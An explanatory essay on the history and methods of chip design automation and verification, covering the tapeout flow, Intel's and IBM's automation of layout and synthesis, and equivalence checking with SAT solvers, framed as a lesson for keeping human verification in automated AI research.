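# What chip design automation teaches about keeping verification human as design is automated

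## How a chip is designed, checked and manufactured

An integrated circuit, or chip, is a small piece of silicon carrying transistors, which act as electronic switches, and the wires that join them. Large processors contain billions of transistors, too many for anyone to draw, so engineers describe what the chip should do, and software turns that description, in several steps, into the patterns that a factory prints on silicon. Electronic design automation (EDA) includes both this software and the programs that check designs. According to the Computer History Museum's *Computer Aided Design Tools Developed for ICs*, IBM engineers were already using computers by 1966 to check circuit designs and convert them automatically into manufacturing patterns. People continued to decide what a chip should do and when it was ready to make, and they still did much of the planning of the checks in between.

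For decades, chip designers have had to decide which checks people must keep when machines do the designing. AI research automation, the use of AI systems to do the research and engineering that produce better AI systems, raises the same question. *The Dawn of Agentic EDA* (Zang, Song and colleagues, 2025) grades chip design on a scale from manual layout to a future stage where "AI drives flow, Human defines intent." The work of the AI agents it surveys must first pass conventional programs, namely a compiler, a timing analyser and a layout-rule checker, before it goes to a person. "Human verification" of chips has thus long meant something narrower than people doing the checking, and finding out what people still do requires going through the checks one at a time.

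### From a sentence to a piece of silicon

A circuit that adds two two-bit numbers is a simple example. Each number can be anything from 0 to 3, so there are sixteen possible pairs of inputs, and the largest sum is 6. The design process begins with a specification, which states what the circuit is supposed to do. For this circuit, one English sentence might be enough: "The block takes two two-bit numbers and outputs their sum on every tick of the clock." The clock is the regular pulse that keeps the parts of a chip in step. The specification of a real processor can run to thousands of pages, much of it also prose.

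An engineer then writes the register-transfer-level description, or RTL, a program-like account of what the circuit does in each clock cycle. In SystemVerilog, one of the two common languages for the purpose, the core of the adder looks like this:

```
logic [1:0] a, b;
logic [2:0] s;
always_ff @(posedge clk) s <= a + b;
```

The opening lines declare two two-bit inputs and a three-bit output. The last line stores the sum of a and b in s at each clock tick. The code doesn't yet specify any gates or geometry.

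Logic synthesis, an automatic translation, turns the RTL into a netlist, which is a list of logic gates and the connections between them. A gate is a handful of transistors that computes one simple function, such as AND (the output is 1 only if both inputs are 1) or exclusive-OR (the output is 1 if exactly one input is). Writing ∧ for AND, ∨ for OR and ⊕ for exclusive-OR, and numbering bits from the right, a textbook netlist for the adder is:

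- s0 = a0 ⊕ b0, with a carry c = a0 ∧ b0
- s1 = (a1 ⊕ b1) ⊕ c
- s2 = (a1 ∧ b1) ∨ (c ∧ (a1 ⊕ b1))

That makes seven gates, plus three storage cells to hold the result. For 3 + 1, or 11 + 01 in binary, the lowest bit is 0 with a carry of 1, the middle bit is 0 and the top bit is 1. The result is 100, which is 4 in binary. A synthesis tool may well produce a smaller or faster arrangement that computes the same function.

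Next, in place and route, software positions the gates on the chip and draws the wires between them. The result is the layout, a set of shapes on many layers. Wire length now matters because a change at the inputs has to pass through up to three gates, and the wires between them, before the top bit of the sum settles. If that takes longer than one clock cycle, the storage cell captures a stale value. An adder with correct logic can therefore still give wrong answers at full speed, so a layout needs a timing check in addition to any logic check.

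Tapeout is the release of the finished layout to the factory. The factory transfers each layer to a photomask, a plate that works much like a stencil, and uses light to print the pattern on a silicon wafer that holds many copies of the chip. Leading-edge chips have more than 60 such layers, each with its own mask, according to SemiAnalysis' 2022 article *The Dark Side Of The Semiconductor Design Renaissance*. *Verifikation*, Höppner's 2020 lecture for engineering students in Dresden, shows the same sequence of steps alongside three kinds of check: functional verification, then timing and sign-off verification, then testing of the manufactured chips.

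### Faithful implementation and right intention

After every step, engineers can check whether the new description does what the previous one did. They call this equivalence checking. Suppose a fault in synthesis put an OR gate where the adder's lowest bit needs an exclusive-OR. The circuit would then compute 1 + 1 as 3. A program can catch this without any information about the adder's purpose, because the RTL and the netlist both have exact meanings, and a single pair of inputs on which they differ proves that they are not equivalent. With only sixteen pairs, the program could try them all. Two 32-bit inputs have 2⁶⁴ possible pairs, which would take nearly 600 years to try at a billion a second, so for larger circuits the tools use logical argument to prove that the two descriptions are equal.

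Now suppose the fault arises earlier, when the designer reads "two-bit numbers" and gives the output two bits as well. The top bit of the sum is lost, so 3 + 3 comes out as 2, and six of the sixteen input pairs wrap round like this. The engineer who writes the tests reads the sentence the same way and works out the expected answers with the same wrap-round, so all sixteen tests pass. Equivalence checking proves that the netlist matches the RTL, and the layout meets its timing. The behaviour is correct if the customer wanted a counter that rolls over like an odometer but wrong if they wanted a calculator, and comparing the RTL, netlist and layout cannot show which they wanted.

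Kaeslin's *Functional Verification*, a chapter of a chip-design textbook, credits A. Richard Newton with distinguishing two questions. While writing the specification, an engineer should ask, "Is what I am asking for what is really needed?", and during design, whether they have designed what was asked for. Much of the field's vocabulary concerns the second question. For example, Abraham (2015), in *Design Verification*, defines two terms that both take the specification as given. Implementation verification means showing that a circuit behaves as the specification requires for all feasible inputs, and design verification means showing that it has certain properties the specification requires.

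Real chips have passed checks on implementation and still failed on intention. *The Trust Problem*, by Janapa Reddi and Tschand, gives the example of Meltdown and Spectre, security vulnerabilities in billions of processors. The hardware worked exactly as its designers meant it to, but the design let information leak. *Are We Ready to Tape Out?*, an October 2026 post by the company SignOff Semiconductors on Design & Reuse, describes a more ordinary case. A designer and a verification engineer read a line about reset behaviour differently, but the tests pass, and the disagreement appears months later in one operating mode during lab testing. The post is a vendor's anecdote and gives no figures for how often this happens, but the mechanism is the same as in the adder example. The company recommends that the people who will build and check the chip review the specification with the architects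 who wrote it.

The step from specification to RTL is awkward to check because the specification is usually prose. From the RTL down, each description of the logic is precise enough for a machine to compare with the next. But somebody has to turn the prose into something a program can check, such as expected answers for a simulation or a property for a formal tool to prove, and can make mistakes in doing so. Janapa Reddi and Tschand write that formal proof moves the need for expertise from writing correct implementations to writing correct specifications. They also note that equivalence checking cannot account for physical effects that appear only in the layout or in manufacturing.

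### Verification, validation and test

Chip engineers use three words for checking that outsiders tend to treat as synonyms. The three activities happen at different times and examine different things, though usage varies somewhat even inside the industry, and some authors call all of them "validation".

| | Verification | Validation of first silicon | Factory test |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | Before tapeout | Between the first chips and the decision to mass-produce | Throughout production |
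| What engineers examine | Descriptions of the design on a computer | A few early chips in a laboratory | Every chip |
| Question | Is the design right? | Does the design work as a physical object, running real software? | Did the factory make this copy correctly? |
| A fault in the adder it should catch | An OR gate in place of an exclusive-OR | A sum that settles too late when the chip is hot | A broken carry wire in one chip out of thousands |

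Engineers run validation on the manufactured chip because simulating the design beforehand is too slow. Mishra, Morad and colleagues (2017), in *Post-Silicon Validation in the SoC Era*, estimate that simulating RTL is about a billion times slower than running the finished chip. Starting an operating system takes seconds on silicon and would take years in simulation, so engineers can properly test whole classes of behaviour only after manufacture. But they can observe only about a hundred signals in any one run of a real chip, whereas a simulator lets them look at practically any signal in the design. By the same account, more than 20 percent of a design's area goes to supporting validation. Finding a configuration in which a new chip powers on reliably can itself take from a few days to a week.

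Abraham (2020) teaches in *Manufacturing Test* that most of the failures validation finds in first chips are logic bugs missed by inadequate simulation or verification, and that the rest are electrical faults and tool errors. Validation ends with a decision to begin mass production or cancel the product. OpenAI entered this stage in June 2026, when it began testing its first chip, which it planned to use for customer queries later that year, according to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026).

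Factory testing looks for physical defects in individual chips. Suppose a speck of dust breaks the adder's carry wire on one chip, so that the carry always reads as 0. The chip still computes 2 + 1 correctly, but it gives 0 for 1 + 1, so testing that input exposes the defect. Factories run such tests on the wafer and again after packaging, and many chips contain extra circuits that test their own memory and logic, as IEEE's *Integrated circuit testing* describes. The expected answers come from the design. The textbook chapter *Behavioral Test and Verification* notes that test engineers traditionally derived them from a netlist they assumed to be correct. Factory tests therefore miss design errors, such as the one that makes the adder give 2 for 3 + 3, because every copy of the chip has the error and matches the netlist.

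### Why tapeout is the gate

Widening the adder's output from two bits to three means changing one character of the RTL from a 1 to a 2. If the engineer notices on the day of writing, the fix takes a few seconds. If the layout already exists, the software has to synthesise, place and route that part of the chip again, and the team has to repeat its checks. After tapeout, the missing bit needs gates, a storage cell and wires, and the chip has none to spare unless the designers scattered unused gates across it. The company then needs a respin, a further round of manufacturing with at least some new masks. Mishra and colleagues add that the time left to fix a bug shrinks as the cost of fixing it rises. Companies often fix a launch date years ahead to catch a selling season, so the team has to resolve any problems it finds in first silicon in the weeks or months that remain.

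Mask prices have risen with each process node, or generation of manufacturing technology. A 2007 trade report that Baas (2007) reproduced for a university course gave $500,000 to $800,000 for a set of masks at 90 nanometres. SemiAnalysis gave over $1 million at 28 nanometres, over $10 million at 7 and around $40 million at 3. More recently, *Re-Spins Get You Fired, Says Intel CEO Lip-Bu Tan* (Nenni, 2026) gave tens of millions of dollars for a set at 3 and 2 nanometres.

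People in the industry disagree about how much of a burden mask costs are. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Disruptive Changes Ahead For Photomasks?*, the lithographer Harry Levinson repeats a colleague's remark that a mask set at $10 million to $20 million is "just a tax" on a complex product whose design cost hundreds of millions. A panellist in Semiconductor Engineering's *Expert Panel Sees History Of Continuous Photomask Innovations* counts masks as a dominant share of one-time engineering costs at the leading edge. The burden seems to depend on the buyer. SemiAnalysis had worked with start-ups that produced 7-nanometre chips for $50 million to $75 million in total, and a $10 million mask set would be 13 to 20 percent of such a budget. Low volumes also raise the mask cost per chip. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Mask Economics Shape High-NA EUV Adoption*, Levinson gives the example of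 an electronics upgrade for the 19 B-2 bombers, where a $10 million mask set would add about half a million dollars to the cost of each of 19 chips, leaving out spares.

For a large company, the delay usually costs more than the masks. When Meta was testing its first in-house chip for training AI, Taipei Times (2025) reported that a typical tapeout takes three to six months and costs tens of millions of dollars, and that a failure means diagnosing the fault and repeating the process. Meta had already scrapped an earlier chip at about the same stage, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Meta Begins Testing its First in-house AI Training Chip*. Engineers cite Intel's Sapphire Rapids server processor as a cautionary tale. It first powered on in June 2020, and SemiAnalysis found that Intel was still revising it two years later, after twelve versions of the silicon. Intel sold enough chips to absorb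 the cost of the new masks, but it could not recover the time it had lost to competitors.

Engineers can sometimes work around a flaw in finished silicon with a software or firmware update, but only if the designers built in enough adjustable parts, which means guessing before tapeout where problems might occur. The adder has no such parts. Anyone on the team can edit its design file until tapeout, but nobody can edit the manufactured chip, so companies concentrate their checking, and their debate over whether it is enough, in the weeks before tapeout. Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, now personally approves designs before they go to the factory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel CEO Lip-Bu Tan stamps out chip bugs*. In May 2026 he told investors that under his new rule the first silicon should be good enough to sell, engineers who need one major revision keep their jobs, and those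 who need more lose them.

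## How software took over layout and logic synthesis

Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, had 2,300 transistors, and people could design it with pencil and paper. The Pentium of 1993 had 3.1 million, about 1,350 times as many. Intel could not hire engineers at that rate, so it automated their work in stages. *Coping with the Complexity of Microprocessor Design at Intel*, by Gelsinger, Kirkpatrick and two colleagues, recounts this history. All four worked on Intel's processors or design tools, and Pat Gelsinger, who managed the design of the 486, later became Intel's chief executive. They warn that the history relies on their memories and must contain errors.

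| Processor | Year | Transistors | How the design became a layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4004 | 1971 | 2,300 | People drew the transistors and the layout |
| 8086 | 1978 | 29,000 | The same, after an attempt at gate-level simulation failed |
| 80286 | 1982 | 134,000 | Engineers wrote RTL first, then translated it into schematics by hand |
| 386 | 1985 | 275,000 | Software placed and wired much of the control logic |
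| 486 | 1989 | 1.2 million | Software turned the RTL for control logic into layout |
| Pentium | 1993 | 3.1 million | The same, with the datapath still drawn by hand |

The datapath is the part of a processor that stores numbers and calculates with them, and it repeats nearly the same circuit for every bit. The control logic determines what the datapath does in each clock cycle and has little regular structure.

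### Drawing transistors by hand

IBM had begun automating earlier, starting with checks and records. *Design Automation in IBM*, by Case, Correia and colleagues, traces the first checking programs to the mid-1950s. They looked for structural mistakes, such as a wire with no source or a gate with too many inputs. In 1958 IBM added a system that tracked engineering changes to each product. The first design step IBM automated was wiring the panels that held circuit cards. A program read the logic diagrams to find which pins had to be connected, then worked out the wires to join them. According to the Computer History Museum, engineers at Fairchild, including James Koford, formerly of IBM, wrote a logic simulator, factory-test generators, and early place-and-route software.

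Most chip layout in the early 1970s was still drafting work. *From CAD To CAE To EDA, Design Tools Have Wrestled With Complexity* (Electronic Design, 2002) describes draftsmen at Fairchild, Motorola and Texas Instruments drawing circuits on boards and cutting the patterns into rubylith, a masking film. Later, technicians traced the drawings into a computer, one set of coordinates at a time, which introduced new errors. People checked for mistakes by eye, using large plots pinned to a wall. Hand layout could pack transistors very tightly, but it was hard to change. *Reverse engineering standard cell logic in the Intel 386 processor* (Shirriff, 2024) describes how Federico Faggin, who designed the Z80 processor, once had to erase three weeks of work because the last few transistors would not fit.

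Intel's engineers also designed the logic transistor by transistor. Their early processors used NMOS technology, in which a gate works only if its transistors have the right relative sizes. Skilled designers saved space with circuits that no standard gate symbol could represent. Some engineers wanted to draw gates instead, but the layout staff resisted because transistor drawings corresponded directly to what they had to lay out. A circuit simulator could check only a few hundred transistors at a time, far too few for a processor.

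In the mid-1970s Intel tried to adopt a method from the mainframe industry, where engineers were already simulating whole designs as networks of gates. Intel wrote a simulator of this kind, LOCIS, and the 8086 team converted its transistor schematics into LOCIS gates. The attempt failed because the generic gates did not behave like the team's unconventional circuits, and the simulator's model of gate delays produced a flood of irrelevant timing warnings.

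Engineers then tried ordinary programming languages. In 1978 they studied the finished schematics of the 8087, a companion chip for arithmetic, and wrote a FORTRAN program that behaved the same way, which let them test the chip's internal code. The program was one of Intel's first RTL models. For the 80286, they wrote the RTL first and then translated it by hand into gates and transistors. To catch translation errors, they simulated both descriptions and compared them signal by signal at each clock phase. Gelsinger and colleagues call the procedure laborious, and every design change meant updating both versions.

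### How software places cells

The 386 team started from the 80286's RTL in 1982. Intel had budgeted 50 person-years for the design and was falling behind when the team decided to automate part of the layout. The team used standard cells, which are ready-made layouts of gates and storage elements. The cells are all the same height, so software can line them up in rows and run wires in the channels between. The team risked the software packing the cells too loosely and making the chip too large to manufacture. Shirriff dissolved the upper layers of a 386 with acid and counted about 70 kinds of cell under the microscope.

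Placement is difficult because cells that share wires should sit close together, but moving a cell closer to one it connects to usually moves it away from another. Suppose a row has four slots spaced one unit apart, with a fixed connection point one unit beyond each end. One wire joins cell A to the left-hand point and one joins cell D to the right-hand point. Three wires join A to B, and three join C to D. The order C D A B needs 12 units of wire. Swapping any two neighbours raises the total to 13 or 16, so a program that tries only these swaps and accepts only improvements would stop here, although the order A B C D needs just 8 units.

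Simulated annealing gets round this by sometimes accepting a worse arrangement. The program proposes a random move and calculates the change in cost, Δ. It accepts any move that lowers the cost. In the standard version of the method, it accepts a move that raises the cost with probability

p = e^(−Δ/T)

where T is a number called the temperature, which the program lowers step by step. In the example, swapping the middle two cells adds 4 units. At T = 10 the program accepts that swap about 67 percent of the time, and from there three more swaps, each an improvement, lead to A B C D. At T = 1 it accepts the same swap less than 2 percent of the time. The program therefore explores widely at first and then settles down. The result is usually good, but a run of practical length cannot guarantee the best arrangement.

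The 386 team used an annealing program called TimberWolf, written by a graduate student at Berkeley. When it scored a layout, it gave extra weight to wires that carried urgent signals. One team member later said that managers would have forbidden the tool if they had known where it came from. Intel found no suitable commercial routing program in 1984, so it wrote its own, which wired each channel repeatedly until it found the smallest height that worked. Engineers then looked for signals that arrived too late, chose stronger cells to drive them, and ran the router again.

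The software placed and wired 2,254 gates in seven weeks. These contained just over 10,000 of the chip's 275,000 transistors, or about 4 percent. Mask designers tidied up the result, which Shirriff describes as a relatively minor job. People still laid out the datapath, the external connections, the memory that held the internal code and a few large logic arrays. This was a sensible use of their time, since space saved in one bit of the datapath is saved 32 times over. The chip was finished ahead of schedule.

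When Intel later moved the 386 to a finer manufacturing process, engineers squeezed the automatically placed blocks by hand. They gained nothing, because larger blocks determined the size of the chip, and the space the engineers saved stayed empty.

### How software turns RTL into gates

TimberWolf arranged the gates in an existing netlist. Producing the netlist from RTL is a separate problem, which IBM solved in practice before Intel did. Earlier researchers had tried to reduce each function to two layers of gates, a form for which good mathematical methods existed. But signals in IBM's chips passed through 20 or 30 gates in a row, and flattening that much logic into two layers produced a huge number of terms. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John Darringer* (2010), the IBM researcher recalls that he gave up on finding the best possible circuit and looked instead for small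 rewrites that improved one part of the circuit without changing what it computed.

The top bit of the two-bit adder shows how this works. It should be 1 when at least two of a1, b1 and the carry c are 1. A direct translation gives

s2 = (a1 ∧ b1) ∨ (a1 ∧ c) ∨ (b1 ∧ c)

which takes five two-input gates. The software then optimises. Factoring out c gives (a1 ∧ b1) ∨ (c ∧ (a1 ∨ b1)), which takes four. The middle bit of the sum already requires x = a1 ⊕ b1, and x can replace a1 ∨ b1 here, because the two differ only when a1 and b1 are both 1, and in that case the first term makes the answer 1 anyway. Only three additional gates remain:

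s2 = (a1 ∧ b1) ∨ (c ∧ x)

The last step is to map these gates to cells in the library. In CMOS, the technology that replaced NMOS, a NAND gate (an AND with its output inverted) needs four transistors, while a separate AND or OR typically needs six. Three NAND gates compute the same function:

s2 = NAND(NAND(a1, b1), NAND(c, x))

This takes 12 transistors instead of 18. A real tool also accounts for speed, and may use a larger cell where a signal would otherwise arrive late. The patent *Method of designing a logic circuitry* (Darringer and Joyner, 1986) describes a similar sequence of translating a flowchart into AND and OR gates, simplifying, converting to NAND or NOR gates, and simplifying again.

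By 1980 Darringer's group had synthesised three chips, one of them with one circuit fewer than the human design. The human designer was sceptical and went through more than 20 pages of diagrams before accepting the result. Then the manager of a late, understaffed project that needed 100 chips tried the software on all of them. After a lot of work and many complaints about the output, the software produced 96 of the 100 without manual changes. Darringer says that by the late 1980s every IBM chip went through the system, although people sometimes had to repair the results.

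Companies' changing needs helped IBM accept circuits that were good but not optimal. *Logic Synthesis Through Local Transformations* (Joyner, Berman and colleagues, 1981) reported that the cost of correcting chips had made correctness more important and using fewer circuits less important. *EDA In IBM* (Darringer, Davidson and colleagues, 2000) adds that the software did not have to find optimal designs, because human designers hadn't found them either, but it did have to meet the same requirements for speed, area and testability.

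Intel combined synthesis with automatic layout to design the 486. It had more than four times as many transistors as the 386 and reused less of the previous design, while the team grew to only about 100 people. Intel again relied on Berkeley, this time for an experimental program called MIS that graduate students were still developing. Gene Hill, who directed microprocessor development, asked Intel's representative at Berkeley whether students' code would be reliable enough. The representative said yes, and Hill transferred 15 unfilled engineering posts from his own budget to the group building the tools.

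A team in Haifa wrote the software around MIS, which compiled the RTL and separated the storage elements from the logic between them. MIS then simplified each block of logic into generic NAND gates. Other software mapped the gates to library cells, put the storage elements back and passed the netlist to the layout tools. Intel used this chain only for control logic. People continued to design the datapath by hand, because its regular structure let them make it denser and faster that way.

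### Checking usually came first

Gelsinger and colleagues noticed that checking was typically the most painful task at each level of description, so Intel automated it first and automated the design work much later. Intel had programs for checking mask layouts in the 1970s, before it had automatic placement. It simulated RTL for the 8087 and 80286 years before software translated RTL into gates for the 486.

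IBM's experience with logic was similar. For its 3081 mainframe, engineers described each chip's behaviour in flowcharts and designed the gates separately, and a program called SAS proved that the two matched. The engineers complained that they had to design the machine twice. Darringer told the Computer History Museum that this had set the stage for synthesis, because he had formal descriptions to start from, human designs to compare with and a way to prove that a generated circuit was right. He dates the proof program to the late 1970s, before synthesis entered production, but Darringer and colleagues give 1982 as the first production use of both, so the gap may have been short. In 1981, however, Case and colleagues already described such comparisons as a key part of IBM's method.

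Commercial tools appeared in roughly the same order. Electronic Design lists layout checking among the industry's first businesses, before the place-and-route companies of the 1980s. Logic simulators were on sale early in that decade, and the first version of Synopsys' synthesis program followed in 1986.

IBM's layout tools are an exception. Darringer and colleagues date its fully automatic layout system to 1972 and its general program for checking layout shapes to 1974. The layout system did some checking of its own and would not start detailed wiring until the placement had passed an audit. It also used a fixed grid of circuits and wiring channels, which left fewer ways for a layout to go wrong. The later checker handled irregular, hand-drawn shapes, which were harder to trust. Programmable logic arrays, regular grids that compute two-layer functions, are a similar exception. IBM was using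 software to simplify their logic by 1974, well before either company could synthesise ordinary logic.

The pattern is therefore strongest for irregular logic. It arose mostly for practical reasons, not from caution about automation. Intel's engineers automated whatever took the most labour, and a checking tool was useful immediately because it could find errors in work done by hand. At IBM, a checking tool also gave synthesis developers a standard their output had to meet.

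### What designers had to give up

Designers also had to accept limits on what they could build, such as the synchronous clock, under which stored values change only at set moments. Once the 80286 team followed this rule, an RTL simulation could ignore delays within each clock phase and calculate only the values at its end. Circuit designers separately made sure that signals settled in time. LOCIS failed partly because it had tried to handle logic and delay together.

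Standard cells also restricted designers, who could no longer adjust each transistor, but Intel could measure a cell once and reuse its layout and timing data thousands of times. The move to CMOS made this restriction easier to accept because clever transistor sizing helped less than it had in NMOS. Designers also had to write in a fixed language. General-purpose languages allowed programs with no clear equivalent in hardware, so Intel defined its own language, iHDL, in 1985 and 1986 and kept it for about 20 years. Gelsinger and colleagues write that the company chose such restrictions "to save verification and allow automation."

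IBM's most influential restriction on designers came from factory testing. By the early 1970s its programs could generate tests for circuits without memory but worked poorly on circuits with storage elements. Edward Eichelberger proposed requiring designers to follow strict clocking rules and to connect all storage elements into a chain, so that a tester could load and read them directly. A test program could then treat the logic between the storage elements as a circuit without memory. The same rules later let IBM check timing separately from function, which made its logic simulations 10 to 100 times faster.

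These rules made circuits larger and slower. In 1973 IBM engineers built a two-chip processor with custom circuits and fitted in four times as much logic as IBM's more regular style allowed. But they had to tune each cell for its position and wiring, so every layout change led to more redesign. Case and colleagues report that the approach took too long for products with short schedules.

IBM relaxed its restrictions in the 1990s, when competition pushed processors towards gigahertz speeds and designers went back to customising individual transistors. It then needed a new class of tools to analyse timing, electrical noise and logic at that level, which supports the claim that the restrictions had been saving verification work. By 2010, Darringer said, the company was returning to synthesis even for processors running above five gigahertz.

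### Resistance and changed jobs

Designers often disliked the new methods. At Intel they were reluctant to give up familiar habits and control over details. Work on the shared cell library became one of the most political assignments in the company because every project wanted its own cells. Early users of IBM's systems found that the programs controlled even where a logic block appeared on a page, and rejected signal names with slight differences that a human reader would have recognized as the same. IBM eased these constraints by letting engineers specify particular pins and wires that the software would not change.

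Some complaints were about real defects in the tools. Designers at IBM could not read the first synthesised diagrams, which used machine-generated names and an unfamiliar arrangement. A small edit to the RTL could also produce a completely different netlist and undo weeks of tuning, until IBM wrote software that preserved the unchanged parts. In other cases, people needed help using the tools. Pentium layout staff used a new symbolic editor as if they were still drawing individual shapes. After basic training and some extra software, their productivity tripled within weeks.

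The new tools also changed engineers' jobs. Synchronous design had already divided Intel's engineers into logic designers, who worried about function, and circuit designers, who worried about voltages, transistor sizes and delays. After logic synthesis arrived, logic designers largely became programmers. On the 386, layout and circuit specialists stopped drawing much of the control logic and concentrated on the datapath and external connections, where their skill made more difference. The industry had once admired the "tall, thin" designer who could take a chip from idea to layout, but specialists took that designer's place. Gelsinger and colleagues do not say how many layout jobs disappeared.

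### What people still design by hand

Much analog design remains manual. Analog circuits, such as amplifiers and the converters that turn sound or radio signals into numbers, work with continuous voltages instead of 0s and 1s. Their behaviour can depend on two transistors matching almost exactly or on a small electrical disturbance from a nearby wire. A designer cannot reduce this behaviour to a logic function and a delay, the simplification that made standard cells so useful for digital work. Specialists also design many standard cells, memory cells and very fast circuits by hand, using software to simulate and check them.

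Automation also slowed above RTL. In the mid-1980s several groups worked on "silicon compilers" that would start from a more abstract description of behaviour, but the industry largely abandoned them in favour of synthesis from RTL. IBM began developing a behavioural synthesis system in 1984 and used it on its own designs. Intel's engineers, however, were still writing the RTL for their processors themselves long after the Pentium.

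## Automatic checks that the output matches the input

The IBM designer who read a synthesised chip's diagrams before trusting them could not have done the same for a 486, let alone a current processor. Engineers could stop reading gates and wires because other programs compared each step's output with its input.

| Check | What goes in | What the program computes | What comes out | What it misses |
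|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence checking | Two descriptions of the logic, such as RTL and a netlist | Whether any input makes their outputs differ | A proof that they match, or an input on which they differ | Timing, and whether the RTL is what the customer needed |
| Design-rule checking | The layout and the factory's rules | Widths, gaps and overlaps of the shapes | A list of places that break a rule | What the circuit does |
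| Layout-versus-schematic comparison | The layout and the netlist | The transistors and connections that the shapes would form | A match, or a list of wrong connections | Errors already in the netlist, and late signals |
| Static timing analysis | The netlist, the delays of cells and wires, and the clock period | The earliest and latest time each signal can arrive | The time to spare on each path | Wrong logic, and mistakes in the timing requirements |

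### Searching for an input on which two circuits differ

Suppose the RTL describes a circuit with inputs a, b and c and the output

f = (a ∧ b) ∨ (a ∧ c)

A synthesis tool can save a gate by factoring out a:

g = a ∧ (b ∨ c)

The two always agree. Now suppose a bug in the tool makes it use exclusive-OR where it should use OR:

h = a ∧ (b ⊕ c)

| a | b | c | f | g | h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | any | 0 | 0 | 0 |
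| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **0** |

The faulty circuit gives a wrong answer only when all three inputs are 1, so one random test misses the fault seven times in eight. Ten random tests still miss it about a quarter of the time. If a circuit with 64 inputs had a fault that appeared for only one input pattern, a billion random tests would have about one chance in 18 billion of finding it.

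An equivalence checker builds a combined circuit called a miter, which *Proofdoors and Efficiency of CDCL Solvers* (2026) describes as standard. The miter feeds the same inputs to both circuits and joins their outputs with an exclusive-OR gate, which outputs 1 exactly when the circuits disagree. The checker then searches for an input that makes the gate output 1. If it finds one, the engineer has a test that exposes the fault. If it proves that no such input exists, the circuits are equivalent.

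Most current checkers give this search to a SAT solver, a program that takes a set of true-or-false conditions and decides whether any assignment of values satisfies them all. Each gate becomes a few conditions. For x = a ∧ b, they are that x can be 1 only if a is 1, that x can be 1 only if b is 1, and that x must be 1 if both are. The checker adds the condition m = 1. For f and g, a solver could then reason as follows:

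1. If a = 0, both outputs are 0 and m is 0, which breaks the condition. So a = 1.
2. If b = 1 as well, both outputs are 1 and m is 0. So b = 0.
3. If c = 1, both outputs are again 1. So c = 0.
4. With these values both outputs are 0 and m is 0. No input is left, so the circuits are equivalent.

For f and h, the solver again rules out a = 0. If it then tries b = 1, f is 1, so h has to be 0, which requires c = 1. Every condition now holds, and the solver returns a = b = c = 1. If it runs to completion, the solver will always find the fault, however rare. It also doesn't have to try every input, since ruling out a = 0 eliminated half of them at once. On large circuits, solvers record the cause of each dead end as a new condition, so they don't reach the same dead end by another route.

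An older method uses decision diagrams, which are flowcharts that test the variables one at a time in a fixed order. The diagram for f tests a first and gives 0 if a is 0. If a is 1, it tests b and gives 1 if b is 1. If b is 0, it gives the value of c. Once the program has merged duplicate parts and removed unnecessary tests, each function has exactly one diagram for a given order. The diagrams for f and g are therefore identical, and the diagram for h is different.

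The method's weakness is that its diagrams can be very large. Donaldson (2026), in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, notes that a diagram's size can vary dramatically with the order of the variables. For example, a circuit might have 32 pairs of inputs and output 1 if both inputs in any pair are 1. Its diagram needs 64 tests when the inputs in each pair are next to each other in the order, but more than eight billion when the first inputs of all the pairs come before the second inputs.

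### Multipliers and moved storage cells

No order of variables keeps a multiplier's decision diagram small, and multipliers are also hard for SAT solvers. The worked example is easy because a, b and c are single bits. The same law for whole numbers, x(y + z) = xy + xz, is a common test problem for solvers. *Proofdoors and Efficiency of CDCL Solvers* proves lower bounds on how large the intermediate facts must be when such proofs are divided up in one natural way.

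Checkers reduce the difficulty by looking for matches inside the circuits. As *ReVEAL* (2025) explains, they simulate both circuits to find internal signals that seem equal, prove each pair equal with a small miter, and merge them, working from the inputs towards the outputs. This helps most when the two circuits have a similar structure. *On Structure-Aware SAT Solving* (2026) removes that similarity with two multipliers that share an extra input w. Both multiply when w is 1 and give 0 when w is 0, but every internal gate of one depends on w and none of the other's do. Kissat, a leading solver, took 1.4 seconds to prove the 10-bit versions equivalent and 5.8 seconds for 11 bits, while an experimental method in the same paper went from 2 seconds to 3. If every further bit also quadrupled Kissat's time, 32 bits would take hundreds of thousands of years.

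Engineers therefore also use what they know about how people build multipliers. *ReVEAL* works out which standard designs an optimised multiplier came from, then compares it with a template that has already passed verification. *Miter-Aware LUT Mapping* (2026) speeds up several kinds of solver by restructuring the miter before they start. If a checker still runs out of time, it has neither found a fault nor proved that the designs match. Engineers then have to divide the problem differently or go back to simulation.

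Storage cells can also lead a checker to report a difference that could never appear on the chip. The simplest checkers pair up the storage cells in the two descriptions and compare only the logic between them. *Using Model Checking to Prove Constraints of Combinational Equivalence Checking* gives a small example in which four storage cells always hold a single 1 and three 0s. The RTL outputs this pattern, or 1111 if the cells ever hold anything else. A synthesis tool can drop the special case because it never occurs. But a simple checker treats the cells as free inputs, tries a pattern such as 1011 and reports a difference. An engineer can tell the checker to assume that exactly one cell holds a 1, but a wrong assumption could hide a real fault, so somebody has to prove it.

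Synthesis tools also move storage cells from one side of a gate to the other to even out delays, which engineers call retiming. After retiming, the storage cells in the input and output no longer correspond, so a checker has to compare the circuits' behaviour over several clock cycles. Intel wrote one program, SALT, to compare the logic between storage cells and another, PEPPER, to handle circuits whose storage differed.

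### How the Pentium team stopped simulating schematics

Engineers at first checked the Pentium's hand-drawn datapath much as they had checked the 80286, by simulating both the transistor schematics and the RTL. They had to write tests that exercised every function. Gelsinger and colleagues recall that these simulations took a lot of computing time and still left gaps, which showed up later as circuit bugs.

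Gadi Singer, who managed the Pentium's design automation, replaced the simulations by combining two programs that Intel already had. One derived the logic implemented by the transistors in a schematic and wrote it out in Intel's RTL language. Parts of the logic synthesis software then converted this description and the original RTL into a standard form and compared them mathematically. The method covered all the circuits between storage cells without simulating any clock cycles. It eliminated test writing for this task and ran in a fraction of the time the simulations had taken.

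The account comes from Singer and three colleagues, who don't say how many mismatches the method found. The proof showed only that the schematics matched the RTL, so the team still had to simulate the RTL itself. Proving that a design meets its specification is a separate problem, which Intel took up after the Pentium's division bug.

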